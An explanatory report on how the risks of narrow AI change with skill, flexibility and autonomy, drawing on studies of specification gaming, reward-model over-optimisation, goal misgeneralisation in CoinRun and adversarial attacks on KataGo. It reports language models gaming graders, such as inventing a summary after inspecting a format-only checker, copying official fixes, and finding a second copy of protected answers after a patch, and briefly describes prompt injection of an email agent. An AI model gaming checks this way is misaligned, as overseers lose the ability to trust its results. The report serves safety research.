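# How the risks of narrow AI systems change as they become more skilled and flexible

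## What narrow and general-purpose AI are, and how their risks are compared

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is built or trained for one task or a small set of related tasks. Examples include chess engines, spam filters, flight controllers and early voice assistants that could set timers and play songs. Many of these are instrumental systems, meaning that people built them as tools for a particular purpose, such as keeping an aircraft stable or answering a spoken request. General-purpose AI can perform many distinct tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained to do. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then translate, summarise or write code.

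Narrow systems have been getting better at their work for decades, and some now also adapt to more conditions and run with less supervision. The major international assessments of AI risk mostly do not address whether better narrow systems only fail less often or begin to fail in the ways general-purpose systems do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) also concentrates on general-purpose AI. The evidence on narrow systems therefore comes from aviation, robotics and game-playing research, which use different vocabularies.

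### Narrow, general-purpose and general

A narrow system can do more than one thing. DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go, yet *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) counts it as narrow because its strength comes from more than 5 million games against itself and does not carry over to other fields. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) offers a practical sign of narrowness. If the context or specification changes a little, a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did.

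Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much stronger notion than general-purpose AI, though the similar names cause a lot of confusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues require slightly less, "most cognitive work", and add that such a system would be highly autonomous. Goertzel, who popularised the term with a book of that title in 2005, concedes that it still lacks a broadly accepted precise definition. General-purpose AI is not defined by comparison with humans, so a chatbot that translates well, drafts passable contracts and plays chess badly is general-purpose but far from AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, describes intermediate levels between the two, with general-purpose systems at average human level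 first, then systems at expert level on most tasks, and then full AGI.

The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is disputed. Goertzel calls the language models of 2023 narrow systems with an unusually wide scope, and legal definitions conflict with each other. For comparing risks, the label matters less than the separate properties people group under it.

### Skill, breadth, flexibility and autonomy

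Skill is how well a system performs its intended tasks. Breadth, or generality, is how many distinct kinds of task it can perform. Flexibility is how far it can adapt to new conditions without anyone rebuilding it. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step. Four ordinary machines show that these properties need not increase together, although talk of "more advanced" AI suggests that they do.

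A chess engine is highly skilled but has little flexibility or autonomy. Morris and colleagues proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. The grid places Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, among the narrow systems that perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. But if the rule for moving the knight changed, a programmer would have to adapt the software. An engine on an analyst's laptop also has almost no autonomy, since it only proposes moves and a person decides whether to play them.

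A robotic lawn mower stands out for its autonomy, though a gardener would do a neater job. It leaves its dock, cuts the grass and returns to charge for weeks without supervision. The simpler models stay inside a boundary wire and turn round when they bump into something. Engineers call this design reactive, meaning that fixed rules link each condition to an action and the machine has no internal representation of the garden. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test AI agents, repeats the standard objection that a purely reactive machine can act only in situations its designer fully considered beforehand.

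An adaptive autopilot is flexible. A conventional autopilot moves the control surfaces according to settings that engineers fixed in advance, while an adaptive one estimates during the flight how the aircraft is responding and changes those settings. This lets it compensate for a damaged rudder, for example. It still only flies the aircraft, it may perform no better than a conventional autopilot in calm air, and a pilot sets the course and can disconnect it.

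A language-model agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, that people set to work on a goal. It has breadth, since the same agent can fix a program and sort receipts. Its skill is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose systems as "jagged", meaning strong on difficult tests and weak on some basic tasks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it can reach, so an agent that must ask before every action has very little autonomy. Flexibility is harder to separate from breadth, because a system that handles many tasks usually copes with a fair range of conditions too. Even so, general-purpose systems often perform worse in new contexts and have trouble with unfamiliar interfaces.

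Researchers do not always keep these properties separate. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, report that "generality" usually means competence across both many tasks and many settings, which combines breadth and flexibility. They mainly argue that a benchmark, meaning a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, cannot measure generality. Any dataset is finite and reflects what was easy to collect, so a high score on ImageNet, a photograph-recognition test, shows skill at ImageNet's categories but not how well a system would do outside them. Skill at a defined task is far easier to measure, with scores that have no equivalent for breadth. For example, Lassiter and Bent describe a common score for robots that must find their way to a target. Each failed attempt gets zero, each successful attempt gets the length of the shortest route divided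 by the length of the route taken, and the results are averaged over all attempts. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5.

"Autonomy" is ambiguous in a different way. In Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By that definition, the lawn mower has hardly any autonomy, however long it runs unattended, while the adaptive autopilot has some. This meaning of autonomy is closer to what this report calls flexibility.

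Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy and generality as separate dimensions, and define autonomy as acting without external direction or control. But their six-level autonomy scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, mixes the two at its lower levels. A system at level 1 performs "a single automated task" and one at level 2 performs a range of them, so a system can move up just by doing more kinds of task. Their point still holds that people can give a system more autonomy only by directing or checking it less often, or less strictly.

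### Training, models and systems

Programmers wrote many older narrow systems as explicit rules, but most AI today, narrow or general, is trained. The system being trained is usually a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm compares it with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can perform the task without anyone having written rules for how to do it.

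Often there is no correct answer to compare with. In reinforcement learning, the designers instead supply a reward, a number that goes up when something desirable happens, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over time. A chess program might receive one point for a win and nothing for a loss. This reward is unusually precise because winning is exactly what the designers want. For a lawn mower, "area covered per hour" is a sensible reward, but it is only a stand-in for a nice lawn.

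Training a general-purpose model takes longer and happens in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular task. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. At this stage they also apply reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human ratings or on answers a computer can check, as in mathematics.

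A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. People use it as part of a system, which combines one or more models with an interface, content filters, tools and permissions. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model can behave as a very different agent depending on its surroundings and tools. They contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them. Both could have identical weights. Fully assessing how dangerous a model is therefore requires knowing what it connects to and who checks its output.

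### The parts of a risk profile

Risk usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition works for ranking hazards but is too coarse for comparing narrow and general-purpose AI, because two systems could have the same amount of risk and fail in completely different ways. A risk profile describes how a system fails: what triggers the failure, how far the harm reaches, how easily people notice it, and whether they can reverse it.

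A thermostat barely counts as AI, so it is a useful lower bound for comparison. Its failures have a few physical causes, such as a dead battery, a stuck relay or a lamp too close to the sensor. The harm is limited to one building. The occupants usually notice the cold within hours and reverse it by turning the dial. But if the house is empty in January, nobody notices until the pipes have burst, and turning the dial can't undo that damage.

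A language-model agent that reads and sends email for its owner can fail because a request is vague or because it hallucinates, meaning that it confidently states something false. One documented hallucination involved nonexistent fares for bereaved passengers. Anyone who knows the email address can also cause a failure deliberately through prompt injection, by sending a message with hidden instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its owner. The harm reaches everyone the owner corresponds with, and possibly any account whose password resets go to that inbox. It is hard to notice because the messages are fluent and few people reread their sent mail. The owner can apologize afterward, but can't undo the disclosure of a confidential attachment.

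The contrast comes from the agent's breadth and its access. Breadth matters because a system that can respond to almost any text can be triggered by almost any text. Autonomy does not explain the contrast, since nobody approves each firing of the boiler and the thermostat therefore has as much autonomy as the agent, arguably more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call access "efficacy" and grade it from 0 to 5 by combining how much a system can change with where it acts (in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly on the physical world). On a plain reading of their grid, a thermostat (slight influence, physical world) and an email agent (moderate influence, through people) both score 3. They present the grid as a heuristic, and in this case the shared score hides how the two systems differ.

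### Malfunction, misuse and loss of control

A profile describes how a failure unfolds. It is a separate matter whether anyone intended the harm, and whether people can still stop it.

A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, such as the invented bereavement fares or a mower that drives into the pond. In misuse, someone uses a system to cause harm deliberately, and the system may work perfectly. Criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and a well-made narrow system can also serve a bad purpose. More skill should reduce ordinary malfunctions but make misuse more effective, so a claim that better systems are safer should specify which of the two it covers. Prompt injection has features of both, because an attacker deliberately causes the system to fail its own user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from unintended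 failures for this reason.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The same report classes it as a malfunction, which makes sense because nobody intends it. It deserves its own heading because people can usually switch off a malfunctioning system and repair it, but in this case they can't. According to the report, loss of control would require a system that has capabilities that can defeat human control, tends to use them that way, and has been deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Based on evidence up to December 2025, the report concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues were describing behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of more serious problems.

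The report's glossary defines loss of control as something that happens with "general-purpose AI systems", which excludes narrow systems by definition. The definition above omits that qualifier, so whether loss of control can happen with a narrow system remains an empirical question.

Some people expect the risks of narrow and general-purpose AI to converge. They think that as narrow systems gain skill, flexibility and autonomy, they will exploit flaws in their objectives, pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions and act before anyone can intervene, as general-purpose systems do. Others expect the risks to stay distinct, because a system that can do only one thing, however well, cannot deceive its operators, acquire new tools or resist a shutdown. On this view, improving a narrow system mostly reduces familiar kinds of accidents, and the more serious dangers arise only when a system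 can do many things or, in one version of the argument, when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence.

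## Greater skill and the exploitation of flawed objectives

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want, as when a mower rewarded for area per hour races over the grass and leaves a poor lawn. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count it among misalignment risks, in which a system pursues an outcome that conflicts with what people wanted although nobody meant any harm. The word "gaming" sounds deliberate, but a mower with no concept of a lawn can do it. (In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the objective is correct and the system learns to pursue something else.)

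People who expect the risks of narrow and general-purpose systems to converge rely partly on the claim that greater skill makes the exploitation of flawed objectives worse. If that is true, a developer who improves a narrow system without fixing its objective may end up with a product that works less well even though its test scores have risen.

### How the score can rise while the result gets worse

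Suppose the mower starts training by moving at random. Almost any change that raises its score at this stage also improves the lawn, because a mower stuck under a hedge covers no ground and cuts no grass. Next, training removes wasted movement, such as driving over the same strip five times, which also improves both the score and the lawn. Once these easy gains run out, the changes that still raise the score make the lawn worse, such as driving faster than the blades can cut or skipping awkward corners where turning takes time. The training algorithm keeps these changes because the score is the only information it has.

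*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula, r = αq + (1 − α)s, where r is the reward, q is real quality, and s is a spurious feature that earns reward without being tied to quality. The weight on real quality is α, which lies between 0 and 1. If α = 0.5, a careful mower with q = 8 and s = 4 scores 6, while a hasty mower with q = 3 and s = 10 scores 6.5. The flawed reward does no damage if the training process is too weak to discover hasty driving, but a stronger process discovers and selects it.

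Designers could try to find a stand-in that no system can game, but theory gives reason to doubt that they will often succeed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues on "unhackable" rewards. Apart from trivial cases, a stand-in is unhackable only if it ranks every way of behaving in the same order as the real aim, and area per hour clearly does not.

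### Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's experiment

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether gaming gets worse with skill, which a list of exploits cannot show. They deliberately gave simulated systems flawed rewards, varied how capable the systems were, and measured both the flawed reward and the true one.

All four of their environments were narrow. In the traffic simulation, one controller set the acceleration of some cars while the rest followed a model of human driving. In the epidemic simulation, another tightened or loosened social-distancing rules. A third dosed insulin for a simulated patient with diabetes, and a fourth played the Atari game *Riverraid*, in which the player flies a plane up a river and shoots at enemies.

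The experimenters wrote nine flawed rewards for these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured a different quantity that sounds equivalent, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Still others measured the right quantity in too small an area.

They also varied capability, mainly by changing the size of the neural network. In the traffic simulation, they changed how finely the controller could adjust acceleration. In the epidemic simulation, they changed how many people were tested at random, and so how accurately the controller could observe infections. In the Atari game, they changed the length of training.

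Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward, but the true reward fell in five of the nine cases.

| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
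| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost to the patient | Yes | No |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Atari game | An added penalty for shooting | No | – |

In the clearest case, the objective was average speed, and a car controlled by the system had to join a busy highway from a ramp. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to park the car on the ramp. This let the highway traffic drive faster and raised the average speed, but the parked car never arrived, and average commuting time got much worse. The behaviour switched abruptly from merging to parking past a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition,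 and they found four of them. They concluded that these thresholds make safety monitoring harder, since tests on a weaker version may reveal no problem. As a partial remedy, they proposed the task of detecting aberrant systems automatically and offered several baseline detectors.

The experimenters chose the flaws, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real products go wrong. In the Atari game, one of the four harmless cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward when smooth movement counted for too little, but longer training eventually did, after both rewards had risen for a while. The result in the glucose case depends on whose aim counts as the true one. Many doctors would call low health risk the better objective, but Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient who has to pay for the insulin and any hospital visit, and who may be unable to afford the medically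 safest plan.

Still, the experiment shows that even a narrow AI system, one that only adjusts the speed of cars, can get worse for people as it gets better at its stated task.

### The over-optimisation curve

The same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the real result changes as a system is optimized more strongly for a flawed reward. They studied language models, which are not narrow, but the flawed objective they used was typical. Developers often cannot write a rule for what makes an answer good, so they collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use its score as the reward.

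Measuring the damage this way normally requires an enormous number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as the imperfect stand-ins.

One of their two ways of optimising was best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers to a question, the stand-in scores all of them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Raising n applies more pressure without changing the language model at all. For this method the gold reward followed the curve

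R(d) = d(a − bd).

R(d) is the average gold reward of the selected answers, on a scale where the unoptimised model scores zero. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would otherwise have written. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, with the divergence given in units called nats. The coefficient a is the initial gain in reward per unit of distance, and b is how fast that gain falls as d increases.

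With a = 1 and b = 0.1, moving a distance of 1 gives a gold reward of 0.9, and a distance of 2 gives 1.6. The curve flattens and peaks at d = a/2b = 5, where the reward is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = 8 the reward is back down to 1.6. At d = a/b = 10 it reaches zero, so the optimised answers are no better than the original ones, and beyond 10 they are worse. Throughout, the stand-in's own score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

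These coefficients are round numbers for easy arithmetic. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000 and then checked its prediction at n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10 nats and d ≈ 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take 25 nats, which requires roughly 200 billion answers to each question. A real curve that turns down within the tested range must have a larger b relative to a than this example does.

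The two coefficients correspond to different faults in the stand-in, one of which is noise. If the stand-in equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is also normally distributed, then some answers score highly partly by luck. The share of the apparent gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus noise. With equal variances, half the gain is real. More optimisation still never makes the expected result worse, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model learns to favour length, and strong optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

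One of their results is evidence against the claim that skill is the problem, though it is weak because they tested only two model sizes. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Both peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between stand-in and gold reward was almost equal. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results, because the two experiments differed. Pan's networks learned their whole behaviour from the flawed reward, and the larger ones could represent exploits that the smaller ones could not, whereas both of Gao's models started from ordinary language training and were compared at the same distance moved. Skill may be harmful only when a model gains it by optimising the flawed reward.

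*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation, but *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models and found that one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

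Aouad and colleagues calculated how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, the achievable gain is proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation risks fitting the stand-in's mistakes. The full formula also adjusts for how many of the compared answers are relevant to a new question. Ignoring that adjustment, 1,000 comparisons support about 7 nats and a million support about 14, so a thousand times more feedback only doubles the safe amount of optimisation. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this form closely.

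### Whether more capable systems game more in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all recent experiments are on language models, and their results conflict on how capability affects the exploitation of flawed objectives. They conflict much less when the different changes developers make to increase capability are considered separately.

Training by reinforcement learning has the most consistent effect on how much models exploit flawed objectives. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unwanted, such as recording an invalid sale to meet a quota. They compared four pairs of models in which developers had made the second from the first by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed the settings more in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative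 terms. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits with much of the training having involved code. Part of the rise may be due to competence, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made a similar comparison within one family of models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives the rates from that comparison as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, the version with added reinforcement learning.

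Giving a trained model more time to reason matters less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming at high reasoning effort than at low effort in all six models they compared, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

Comparisons between successive commercial models are the hardest to interpret. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, and *EvilGenie* (2025) also found less gaming among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models.

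Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, show how quickly such a trend can reverse. They examined successful attempts at repairing real software for deliberate cheating, most often copying the official fix from the project's stored history. The share of tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5 among Anthropic's models, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol among OpenAI's. Within a few months, it fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because they did not equalise the models' access to the project history and the internet, and a change in access could explain some of it.

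Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a result that points the other way in *SpecBench*. They asked coding agents to build whole programs, showed them tests of individual features, and withheld tests that combined the features. They measured gaming by the gap between the two pass rates, which was smaller for stronger models. But a weak agent that tries honestly and fails to make the features work together also produces a gap, so this measure mixes incompetence with exploitation. Among the worst cases, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. This finding is more relevant to skill in practice, because people give better systems bigger jobs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise found more gaming on harder tasks across most of the models and games tested.

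*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a change similar to the abrupt ones that Pan and colleagues saw. In its training environment, visible gaming appeared only above a certain model size, together with a measurable ability to predict what the flawed grader would accept.

This evidence does not support a simple rule that better systems game their objectives more. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of scale from rates across different models, because those models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence it reviewed on reward hacking as consistently positive but weak, and mainly questions whether the behaviour would appear under natural conditions. There is better support for the narrower claim that more optimisation against a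 flawed score tends to produce more gaming of that score, and that developers can bring the rate back down, at least for the exploits they know about. Many skilled narrow systems also get their skill from reinforcement learning, so this claim probably applies to them too, though Pan and colleagues' simulations are still the most direct evidence.

### Why few actions might keep exploits small

A traffic controller that exploits a flaw in its reward can park a car on a ramp but can't do much else. On this view, a skilled narrow system can take so few actions that its exploits stay local, and engineers can patch them one by one.

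General-purpose models can exploit flawed objectives in ways that narrow systems cannot. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. It opened the program that would grade its work, saw that the program checked only the format, and invented a summary. A narrow AI system that controls traffic cannot open or understand its grading program. It finds exploits only by trial and error in training, and if its weights stay fixed afterwards, testers can look for those exploits before anyone relies on it. Theory also suggests that narrow systems carry less risk. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues in which strong optimisation of an imperfect objective leads to catastrophe with high probability, but that model assumes a large space of possible outcomes. Some general-purpose models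 trained to cheat at one task also begin to misbehave at others, whereas a narrow system has no unrelated tasks to which misbehaviour could spread.

But a short list of actions still allows many behaviours. A controller that chooses ten times a second whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate has 59,049 possible sequences of actions in one second. The exploit on the ramp used only ordinary braking. To prevent it, engineers would have had to correct the reward, because removing the ability to brake would have made the car more dangerous.

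A system with only a few available actions can still affect many people. The epidemic controller could do little more than tighten or relax restrictions, but each decision applied to an entire simulated population. Having few actions limits the kinds of harm a system can cause, but the number of people it affects depends on what those actions control.

Patching a flawed reward works when someone notices the problem, which requires measuring something other than that reward. Anyone watching the ramp would see a parked car. There is no such visible sign when an insulin controller gradually becomes more expensive than its patient can afford, and Pan and colleagues found no abrupt change to detect in that case.

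A patch can also block one exploit and leave another open. In one of Luo and colleagues' repairs, engineers blocked the command that an agent had used to read a protected answer. The old exploit no longer worked, but in one in seven fresh attempts the agent found another readable copy of the protected material elsewhere in the system. The engineers deleted that copy, and no later attempt got through. A narrow system has fewer alternative routes than a coding agent with a command line, so it should need fewer rounds of patching. Engineers still have to train or run the system again after each patch and see what it does, since checking that the old exploit fails is not enough.

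Gao and colleagues calculated how much developers could gain by periodically collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds improves the result by an amount proportional to the logarithm of k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The extra rounds counter the effect that makes results decline, but they don't recover the gain lost to noise.

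General-purpose models have one advantage here, because people can tell them in words not to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit instructions substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. A traffic or insulin controller cannot read instructions, so its developers have to rewrite the reward and retrain it. If they also enlarge the network, good results from the smaller version are weak evidence that the new one is safe, because Pan's smaller traffic controllers merged well.

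## Greater flexibility and behaviour in untested conditions

Testing a narrow system before release works best when people then use the same system in the same conditions. Flexibility makes both less likely. Engineers call the range of conditions for which they have designed and tested a system its operating envelope. People value flexible systems largely because these systems keep working near or beyond the edge of that range.

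Training on varied conditions is the most common source of flexibility. Developers might train a robotic mower on thousands of simulated gardens and then freeze its weights. The mower copes with a new garden because it has learned something the training gardens had in common. Testers can run the mower as often as they like, but they can't list every garden it will be used in, and they usually can't tell from good results which common feature it relies on.

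Some systems keep adjusting their parameters during operation, as an adaptive autopilot does in flight. Testers can check the starting values and the rule for adjusting them, but not the values the system will have in six months. Two copies that started out identical may behave differently by then.

A system can also adapt with all its parameters fixed if it has a memory of recent events. For example, a walking robot whose network receives the last few seconds of joint readings can change its gait on ice. Testers have the robot's final weights, but its behaviour depends on what has just happened as well as on current conditions. A controller that reads one of ten sensor levels has ten possible inputs. If it also uses the previous five readings, it has a million, and with a longer memory there are too many to test.

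### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

The clearest experiments are on frozen systems that learned from varied conditions. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to collect a coin at the right end. A program generates the levels, so researchers can always make new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reported that agents with enough training levels and training time learned to play almost perfectly on all levels.

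In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels where a coin was always at the far right. The agents got ten points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

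In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it were maximising a different reward, so it earns little of the real one. The reward itself is specified correctly, unlike in specification gaming.

Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal. First, an easier goal, such as moving right, must match the real one during training but differ from it later. Second, training must be varied enough to produce skills that carry over, because otherwise the agent memorises sequences of moves and gets stuck in a new level. So the variety that makes an agent flexible also makes this failure possible. An agent that competently heads for the wrong place does more damage than one that gets stuck, and people take longer to notice it.

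To find out which goal the agent had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. But the critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall. Two parts of the same trained system had learned different wrong goals, and an engineer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour incorrectly.

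In one maze game, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers intended.

They also proposed a formal test for distinguishing a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares how probable the agent's path is under two hypotheses: that the agent is pursuing some goal, and that it is just following a fixed set of reactions. If the reward is low and the goal hypothesis fits better, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal hypothesis and 30 under the other (lower means more probable). For an agent that got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours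 the second hypothesis. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

A score can mislead without a baseline for comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels. A script that had no information about the coin, and just kept moving right with random jumps, bumped into it in 55.5%, so the agent's score is weak evidence of even partial success.

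When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and more randomisation helped further.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The CoinRun agents failed after someone changed the game, but KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, fails badly even under the ordinary rules. It learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations using a neural network. Its developers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

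Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network during training and play, but it had no access to the weights and could make only legal moves. The first version won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

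So the researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a deeper weakness. A Go player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, which it then captures. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

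The attacker won every one of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without help from a computer.

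The attacker steers every game towards the weakness, so these win rates do not measure how often KataGo blunders in normal play. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before. They also say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But their results show that a program can be far above human level on average and still play below human level in some positions.

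KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The old attacker then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more than twice as much of the special training, along with two others. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that, unlike KataGo's, does not work outwards from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suspected that this local processing caused the mistake. None of the defences held against newly trained attackers.

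| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written ring positions, 2023 network | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written ring positions, 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written ring positions, 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
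| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences generally forced attackers to use more computation, and the separately trained attacker became nearly harmless once the defender searched more. But KataGo's training against one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to rings of a different size or with different stones inside, even though humans find all the ring attacks about equally easy to counter.

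### Waymo's school-bus failures

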